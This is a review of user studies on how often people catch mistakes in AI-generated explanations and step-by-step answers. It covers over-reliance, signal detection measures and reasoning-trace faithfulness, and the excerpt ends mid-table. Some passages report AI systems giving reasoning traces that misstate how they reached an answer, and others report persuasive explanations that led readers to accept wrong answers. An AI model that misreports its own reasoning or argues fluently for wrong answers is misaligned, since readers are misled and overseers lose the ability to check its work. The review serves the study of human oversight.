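# How well people catch mistakes in AI-generated explanations and step-by-step answers: the user studies

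## What it means to catch or miss an AI mistake

AI systems that answer questions usually supply more than the answer. Some highlight the words in a document that most influenced a recommendation, and chatbots add a paragraph of argument or write out a calculation line by line. A reader can in principle use this material to check the answer and reject it if it is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often people do so, mostly by showing them answers the researchers already knew to be right or wrong and recording which ones they accepted. In this field, an *explanation* is any reason that accompanies an AI answer, and a *step-by-step answer* is one that includes the steps leading to it, as in a worked solution or a proof.

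Take an invented problem at the level of a school arithmetic book. A baker makes 6 trays of 16 rolls. She sells a third of the rolls in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon. How many does she have left? Suppose an AI system returns this solution:

1. The baker makes 6 × 16 = 96 rolls.
2. In the morning she sells 96 ÷ 3 = 32 rolls.
3. In the afternoon she sells half, which is 32 ÷ 2 = 16 rolls.
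4. She has 96 − 32 − 16 = 48 rolls left.

The correct answer is 32, not 48. To catch the error, a reader can go back to the problem at step 3, check what the "half" is half of, and notice that 64 rolls remained after the morning. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, because every calculation is correct. The reader can also solve the problem alone and compare answers, which shows that 48 is wrong but not where the solution went wrong.

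An answer can be correct even when one of its steps is wrong. If the baker had sold half of her rolls in the morning, she would have sold 48 and had 48 left. Half of either number is 24, so the same confusion at step 3 would still have led to the correct answer.

### Where the steps come from

A language model is a computer program that produces text roughly a word at a time. Its developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that developers mostly do not understand the strategies a model acquires in training. A reasoning model is a language model that produces a long stretch of intermediate text, called the *reasoning trace*, before its final answer. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows users the full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems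 to be a summary, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

A trace may not be an accurate record of how the model got its answer, even though it reads like someone thinking aloud. When researchers at Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. In another case, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the computation the researchers found inside the model. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so we know from these cases that a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

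*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and adds that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. A right answer, valid steps and a faithful record are therefore separate things. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how often right answers come with valid steps. They trained small language models on synthetic school-style problems for which a program can check every step of a trace. On problems no longer than those in training, right answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which required more operations than any in training, 31.6% of right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, as step 3 does in the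 baker's solution. The 31.6% figure comes from very small models on artificial problems and may not apply to commercial systems. However, the incentive to reach the right answer regardless of the steps does carry over, at least in part. Puduppully and colleagues note that prominent published recipes for training reasoning models reward the final answer without checking whether the steps support it.

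The wording of a step also reveals little about its role. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its solution many times from each point in a trace, to measure how much each step changed its chance of reaching the same final answer. In one trace, two remarks about a possible mistake looked alike, but one left that chance unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models asked to identify the steps that mattered succeeded only partially.

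Researchers disagree about how often traces are unfaithful. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and counts the trace as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave the hint out and still be faithful. Readers can catch mistakes without resolving much of this dispute, because they can find a faulty step without knowing anything about the computation behind it. Faithfulness starts to matter when readers stop checking the steps and infer that the answer is probably right because the system appears to think carefully.

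### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

An answer is right or wrong, and a reader accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | correct acceptance | false alarm |
| **Answer is wrong** | miss | catch |

The *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers that readers miss. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that readers reject. In studies where people judge whole solutions, a miss means accepting a faulty solution, and a false alarm means reporting an error in a sound one.

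*False trust* uses the same misses with a different denominator. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It helps users judge how far to rely on answers that have passed inspection, whereas the miss rate is useful to researchers studying what happens to errors. False trust depends heavily on the *base rate of errors*, the share of all answers in the study that are wrong. Readers who accept answers by coin toss will have a false trust equal to the base rate. A figure of 45% is therefore slightly better than chance if half the answers are wrong, but far worse than chance if only a tenth are.

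*Discrimination* means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. A person can avoid false alarms by accepting every answer, or avoid missing errors by rejecting every answer, without telling right from wrong. Discrimination is the basis of appropriate reliance, the ideal in research on how people rely on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, says appropriate reliance requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Over-reliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong, though some researchers define it more narrowly. In the scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses, a person over-relies only by changing a correct first answer to match wrong advice. Someone who made the AI's mistake independently does not count, since nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI. A related measure, the switch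 fraction, records how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses it only to describe reliance, and uses separate scores for good and bad AI outputs to assess whether the reliance was appropriate.

*Localisation* is pointing to the step that contains the error. It is a stricter test than rejecting the answer, because a reader can reject the baker's solution on a hunch. Step 4 of that solution ends in a wrong number only because it uses a wrong number from step 3. To handle such inherited mistakes, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) defines the task as finding the first wrong step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with planted errors in which people reading plain-text solutions judged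 73.5% of them correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time.

### The same explanation at two error rates

None of these measures is enough on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose that readers accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without an explanation, and that adding an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%. This pattern is plausible, since *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations can raise acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. The table shows the results for 100 answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time and 100 from one that is right 50% of the time.

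| Invented figures, per 100 answers | AI right 80%, no explanation | AI right 80%, explanation | AI right 50%, no explanation | AI right 50%, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 72 | 40 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 16 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected (catches) | 12 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | 8 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct judgments | 76 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
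| False trust | 11% | 14% | 33% | 40% |

With the better AI, correct judgments rise from 76% to 80%, and a researcher who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped. With the weaker AI, they fall from 70% to 65%, even though readers behave identically in both cases. The results differ because the explanation leads readers to accept more answers, and more of the better AI's answers are right. With the explanation, readers make 10 more correct judgments per 100 right answers and 20 fewer per 100 wrong ones, so it breaks even when the AI is right two thirds of the time.

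Even where accuracy rises, misses go from 8 to 12. Someone who accepted every answer from the better AI without reading it would score exactly 80%. Whether fewer false alarms are worth more misses depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but both count equally in an accuracy figure.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two effects. It was developed for tasks in which people look for a faint signal among noise, and it distinguishes sensitivity (how well someone tells the cases apart) from a general leaning toward one response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is *z*(acceptance of right answers) − *z*(acceptance of wrong answers), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The measure of leaning, *c*, is minus half the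 sum of the same two *z* values, and a negative *c* means a tendency to accept. In the invented example, *d′* falls from 1.09 to 1.03 and *c* falls from −0.29 to −0.77, so the explanation has made readers much more willing to accept answers and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses statistical decision theory to make a similar separation between the probability of following the AI and the ability to tell situations apart.

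The same term can mean different things in different studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so a "false alarm" in that paper means accepting wrong advice, which would be a miss if the task were to detect errors.

### Design choices that change the result

A miss rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was set up, including whether the researchers told people to look for errors. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to mark each solution as correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, to name the faulty step. Someone using an AI system for homework help gets no such instruction. Results from people who were told to look for errors are probably best read as an estimate of what readers can catch, and people may well catch fewer in everyday use.

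It also matters where the errors come from. A *planted error* is one that researchers insert into a sound solution. Zhou and colleagues drew on a set of solutions with nine types of planted error, including miscalculations, missing steps, wrong units and confused formulas. Because researchers know exactly where a planted error is, they can score how well people locate it, and they can also compare types of error. A *natural error* is one that the model made itself. It is closer to what users encounter, but someone has to work out where it is, and the surrounding text may fit it better because the model wrote the rest of the solution around it.

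Researchers also choose the base rate of errors, and they often set it far from what a user would see. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong answers. They reasoned that false trust is rare when an AI is nearly perfect, so every kind of explanation looks good whether or not people evaluate anything. Zhou and colleagues used wrong solutions nine times out of ten so that each participant would see all nine error types without having to review eighteen problems. A participant who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 90%.

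The invented example above assumed that readers keep the same acceptance rates whatever the base rate, but real people may not. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, rare targets are easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the searcher's criterion, meaning how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target. Reading a proof differs from scanning a suitcase, and the size of the effect may not transfer. But if a similar effect does hold, studies in which half the answers are wrong will understate how often people miss a reliable AI's occasional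 errors.

The checker's own ability to solve the problem also matters. Someone who can work out the baker's rolls can check the answer without relying on the AI's steps. To prevent this, Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly too little to verify the answer. Zhou and colleagues instead gave undergraduates grade-school problems. Palod's design mainly measures how persuasive an explanation is to someone who has little else to go on, while Zhou's mainly measures how carefully a competent person reads. Bansal and colleagues note that if the AI is far more accurate than the people checking it, those people may get wrong everything that it gets wrong, and so have little chance of spotting its errors. Their study therefore used tasks and examples on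 which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

Time and money affect how hard people try. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit on individual questions, and readers of the plain-text solutions took about 65 seconds per question. The researchers excluded four participants who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 per question. Excluding them makes sense if they were guessing or distracted, but people outside the laboratory also hurry. Palod and colleagues paid $3.00 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment because they were concerned that people with nothing at stake would accept or reject answers without engaging with the explanation. Under this scheme, a miss and a false alarm each lost the reader the same $0.25. Unequal rewards can change what people find. In the visual search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they improved the detection of rare targets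 compared with equal rewards, although how often a target appeared had a stronger influence than its reward.

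## Experiments that add an explanation to the AI's advice

A simple way to test an explanation is to give one group an AI's recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with an explanation, then count how often each group follows the recommendation. If the explanation helps people check the advice, those who see it should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

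By 2020 researchers had run such experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, and many reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these results and found that in every one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

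A gap that wide makes any gain hard to interpret, because an explanation that merely sounds reassuring would raise the score by getting people to follow the AI more often.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues removed this automatic gain by matching the AI's accuracy to their participants'. When a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so always deferring to the AI gains nothing on average. To beat both the AI and their own unaided score, people have to defer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

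The researchers used three tasks. In two, participants read 50 short reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, and decided whether each was positive or negative. People in a pilot study had judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third task, participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The questions require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. The AI answered 65% of them correctly, and people in the pilot 67%.

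Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. One version highlighted only the words that favoured the AI's answer, and another also marked the words against it in a different colour. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was an argument of up to two sentences. The arguments for right answers came from the preparation book. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers, which participants saw when the AI was wrong, in the same tone and at about the same length.

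The study had 1,626 participants, around 100 in each condition. After every item, they learned whether they had been right. They earned 5 cents for each review they judged correctly or 30 cents for each correct LSAT answer, with bonuses for high scores. Someone who followed the AI on every beer review would have got 8 of the 50 wrong and missed the bonus, which required a score above 90%.

With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, participants judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Participants with this advice were also more accurate than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, accuracy with highlighted words was 88%.

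The average combined two opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, without listing percentages. One-sided explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations simply made people agree with the AI more often, since a participant who follows wrong advice gives a wrong answer.

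For the book reviews, however, the highlighted words improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5% compared with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned from the feedback to trust the AI less. Participants' comments are consistent with this, since 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions. A convincing explanation seems to mislead people less when they can easily see the right answer without it.

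Showing both sides was meant to make people more sceptical when the AI was more likely to be wrong. In each set of reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which its confidence was lowest. The adaptive explanations reduced agreement with the AI on those reviews but didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25, so trusting it less on all of them would have led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Having a person choose the highlighted passages didn't significantly raise accuracy either, although more participants rated those explanations useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews).

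The researchers asked participants how they had used the AI. Of the coded responses from people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Other participants read the highlighted words to get through the review faster. The layout may have encouraged this, since participants in the review tasks saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to stick close to the first opinion they see.

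### When the explanation is fluent prose

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues could find no program that wrote reasonable explanations for their LSAT questions. By 2023 ChatGPT could write a paragraph arguing for almost any answer, so researchers could test whether people do better with fuller explanations than with highlighted words. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on fact-checking. The claims participants judged were hard because they came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

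Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation it had written from those same paragraphs. The fourth saw a "contrastive explanation", in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and, alongside, that it was false. The fifth saw the retrieved paragraphs and the third group's explanation.

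Over all claims, people's accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the retrieved paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They needed about 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. The comparison changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgments when ChatGPT was wrong |
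|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants judged 35% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong, and because every claim was either true or false, this means they missed 65% of its mistakes. They would have done better on these claims without help. They also spent about the same time on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones don't seem to have slowed them down. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so someone who copied every verdict without reading the explanations could have expected to beat the group's 74%.

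The 65% miss rate for wrong explanations is based on only roughly 70 judgments, since 16 people judged 20 claims each and ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of them. The comparison also doesn't include a group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the miss rate reflects the combined effect of the two. Some participants might have followed the verdict just as readily without the explanation.

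The contrastive explanations brought participants' accuracy back up to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right. Participants had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could argue well for either side. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote one paragraph repeating that he was third and another correctly placing him fifth. Participants most often chose the argument that seemed stronger (41.8% of written comments). Another 26.9% of comments described cases where both arguments supported the same answer, despite ChatGPT's instructions to argue both sides, and this agreement revealed the right answer. Researchers have since tested two-sided explanations on exam answers.

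Si and colleagues also looked at how participants caught wrong explanations. The most frequent reason, at 40.7%, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York City cemetery. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. Most of the other catches came from personal knowledge or guessing.

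### Separating the answer, the explanation and the sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison that Si's experiment lacked. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with three clickable sources, and one with both the explanation and the sources. Participants did not know how often Theta was right and got no feedback.

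The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and tended to be accurate. The researchers took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Most people's first guess was therefore wrong and often matched Theta's wrong answer, which explains why participants who saw only Theta's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

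The last two columns of the table below give *d′* and *c*, two signal detection theory measures calculated from the pooled percentages. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a stronger general tendency to accept.

| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
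| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This confirms, for prose written by a language model, what Bansal found for highlighted words and short arguments. Acceptance rose more for right answers, so participants' total score went up slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7% correct, but most of the change was a greater willingness to accept answers, whether right or wrong. When explanations came without sources, participants gave almost the same ratings for how well they justified right and wrong answers, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a scale from 1 to 7.

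The explanations also discouraged further questions. Participants wrote down a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when Theta gave only a wrong answer, but 27.6% of the time when it also gave an explanation. In a real conversation, that question might have exposed the error or led to another persuasive explanation. Theta never replied, so the experiment cannot show which.

Sources had a better effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and participants took longer over the wrong ones. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who chose to click may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with, so the difference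 doesn't reliably measure the effect of clicking.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit on those answers. People also opened sources slightly less often when they had an explanation to read, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Si's small experiment, people similarly caught fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes with both the paragraphs and the explanation than with the paragraphs alone. Most chatbots give an explanation by default, so their users rarely get source material without one.

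Contradictions helped participants catch wrong answers here too. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes and then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations did not. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. A miss rate of 69.7% is still very high, because a reader could have found these errors with a rough division, and the researchers judged that most people would be able to notice them.

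The two experiments used GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, which newer models have since replaced. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will less often have the clue that helped them most in these experiments.

### How right people think the AI is

People can accept an answer while having doubts about it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments that measured those doubts by comparing how confident people were in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. People are well calibrated if, for instance, the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. The usual score for this, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect.

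The model's own confidence was much closer to its true accuracy than the confidence of people who had read its standard explanations. This held for every model tested and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people mainly overestimated the models' accuracy, and many gave high ratings to answers on which the model had a poor record. The models were also overconfident on these questions, but less so. The models' confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey to readers.

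Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in participants' confidence in their own answers. An explanation raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 when Theta was wrong, and from 4.55 to 5.26 when it was right. The length of the explanation probably matters too. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. They add that developers tune language models to human preferences, which would push the models toward such explanations.

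### Checking has to cost less than solving

By 2022, explanations seemed to fail so regularly that some researchers blamed the human tendency to take mental shortcuts. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) disagreed, arguing that people choose more or less sensibly between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Most earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task took to do, so the explanations gave people no new reason to check.

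In a simplified version of the argument, a task has two possible answers, so rejecting one gives the other. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *b* the person's loss from a wrong final answer, *k* the effort of checking, and *s* the effort of solving the task alone. Accepting the answer unchecked leads to an average loss of *p* × *b*. Checking is worth doing only if *k* is less than *p* × *b*, and it is better than solving the task alone only if *k* is also less than *s*. An explanation can reduce over-reliance by lowering *k*. If *s* is already small, people can do the task themselves, so the explanation makes little difference. If *p* is tiny, checking is worthwhile only if it takes almost no effort.

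Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Mazes suited the test because the researchers could make them harder to solve without making the explanation harder to follow. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in earlier research. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance. Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to understand, and over-reliance fell more when it was easier. In another, people over-relied less when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

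Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the Bansal study, generalized this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it truthfully describes how the AI reached the answer matters much less. They give the example of a maze with a highlighted path, where a person can confirm that the maze has a way out by following the path and checking that it never crosses a wall. They compare this to a well-known class of problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

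Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. A highlighted path that runs through a wall shows that the AI has made a mistake, but not that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the AI would have to draw a path to all three, because a path to one doesn't show how far away the others are. The task also matters when the AI highlights text. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born, but a line of praise from a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

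Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, two of which came from the Bansal study, people did as well when they saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The division is striking, but Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results when they labelled them, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment. They call it a spectrum themselves. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and then observed what people did.

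### Testing the account on the earlier results

The account explains the Bansal results well. To check whether the highlighted words represent a beer review fairly, you have to read the review, and then you no longer need the AI. Participants took only about 17 seconds per review anyway. The LSAT questions took around a minute, but judging an argument for one option means working through the same logic as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues make this point about tasks that require reading a passage.

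Fact-checking is harder to fit into Fok and Weld's account. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's explanations often quoted Wikipedia, so they resembled the encyclopedia sentence about Einstein. But participants who saw only the explanation couldn't look up the quotations, and some gave them as their reason for believing the explanation even when its reasoning was wrong. So far this agrees with Fok and Weld, because the quotations persuaded some participants who couldn't verify them.

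Participants who also had the ten paragraphs could have verified the explanation, and the researchers had added citations to show where each statement came from. These participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly more than people who had the paragraphs without the explanation, so they evidently read the paragraphs. They caught 43% of ChatGPT's mistakes, while people who never saw its verdict caught 54%. The groups were small, so the gap may be partly chance. If it is real, being able to check an answer does not fully protect readers who have already read a fluent argument for it.

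Kim's contradictions raise a similar difficulty. Seeing that 213 million is about half of 430 million takes almost no effort, and the explanation supplied both numbers. Vasconcelos and colleagues could fairly reply that participants also had little to gain from being right, since Kim paid everyone a flat $3.75. Their maze study with higher rewards supports that reply. But Bansal did pay for accuracy, and one-sided explanations still hurt there when the AI was wrong. The effort of checking seems to be one important influence among several, so people may not check an answer even when checking is easy.

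However, not every miss should be put down to carelessness. Fok and Weld distinguish reliance that turns out badly from reliance that was a bad policy to begin with. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. The questions in Kim's experiment were chosen so that Theta was right half the time and unaided people less than half the time. Participants did not know those figures, but following Theta was not unreasonable if they had no way to tell whether an answer was right.

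If this account is right, the benefit of step-by-step answers probably depends on the problem. Checking a four-line solution to a school arithmetic problem takes about as long as solving the problem. For a long calculation or a difficult proof, following the steps may be far quicker than finding them, provided the reader knows enough to follow them. Fok and Weld also state this condition, since a person who doesn't know what counts as a valid path can't check the solution to a maze.

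### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader test that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The paper put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

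People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on these two features and more on the type of task and how good people are at it.

That conclusion may be too sweeping for explanations. The analysis compared results with and without an explanation, but did not separate explanations that let people verify the answer from those that did not. The pooled results also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than with others. More importantly for catching mistakes, they compared overall performance, which can stay level while people miss more of the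 AI's mistakes, as happened with the beer reviews and LSAT questions in the Bansal study.

Relative skill did make a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design on different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That fits the book reviews in the Bansal study, where the AI made mistakes that most people would not have made.

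The experiments in this analysis mostly predate language-model explanations. Si and Kim later tested those explanations directly, and their results on over-reliance agree with Bansal's. Kim also found evidence that giving readers sources they can open, alongside the explanation, may partly remedy over-reliance.

### Rejecting an answer without finding the mistake

All of these experiments score the final decision, so rejecting a wrong answer counts as catching the mistake, whatever the reason. Some participants were reacting to the form of the response rather than to an error in it. In Kim's exit questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. This counted as a catch when Theta was wrong and as a false alarm when it was right. With only two possible answers, guessing at random catches half of the mistakes on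 average.

The comments that Si and colleagues collected come closer to showing what people noticed, because participants described how they reached each judgment. But neither that study nor the experiments by Bansal and Kim required participants to mark the faulty sentence. A participant who rejected ChatGPT's verdict on Charles Evans Hughes might have noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, or might have vaguely remembered that he was buried in New York.

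Si and colleagues classed an explanation as correct if its verdict was correct, without grading the reasoning, so they didn't count mistakes in explanations that reached the right verdict. A participant who believed a false statement about Neptune and agreed with ChatGPT that the claim was true would have been marked correct despite missing the error.

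## Experiments that show or hide the reasoning behind hard answers

A reasoning model can give people far more to read than the highlighted words and short paragraphs in the experiments above. Palod and colleagues tested whether this text helps people who can't solve a problem themselves, which is often why people turn to an AI. They showed participants DeepSeek R1's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and varied how much reasoning came with each answer.

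The researchers put 25 high school graduates in each of five groups. Everyone judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong. Four problems were the same for all participants, and the other four came at random from a larger set. The groups differed in what appeared with the answer:

- *Answer only*: nothing else.
- *Reasoning trace*: the full text R1 had produced before answering.
- *Summary*: a shorter version of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote under instructions to stay below 250 words.
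- *One-sided explanation*: an argument that the answer was correct, even when it wasn't, from another model, DeepSeek V3.
- *Two-sided explanation*: reasons from DeepSeek V3 why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be incorrect.

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Pairing each x with −x removes the exponential, because 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. This leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. The trace contains this rule, a remark questioning it, a fresh derivation, and then the remaining integral worked out line by line. The summary keeps the rule but replaces the working with "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader who knew some calculus could check that part of the trace but not of the summary. R1's answer was right, but the two-sided explanation still included a case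 against it, which listed possible slips, such as a wrong sign leading to option B, without identifying a real one.

### Which answers people accepted

In the table below, *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (the leaning towards accepting, when negative) come from the acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
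| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
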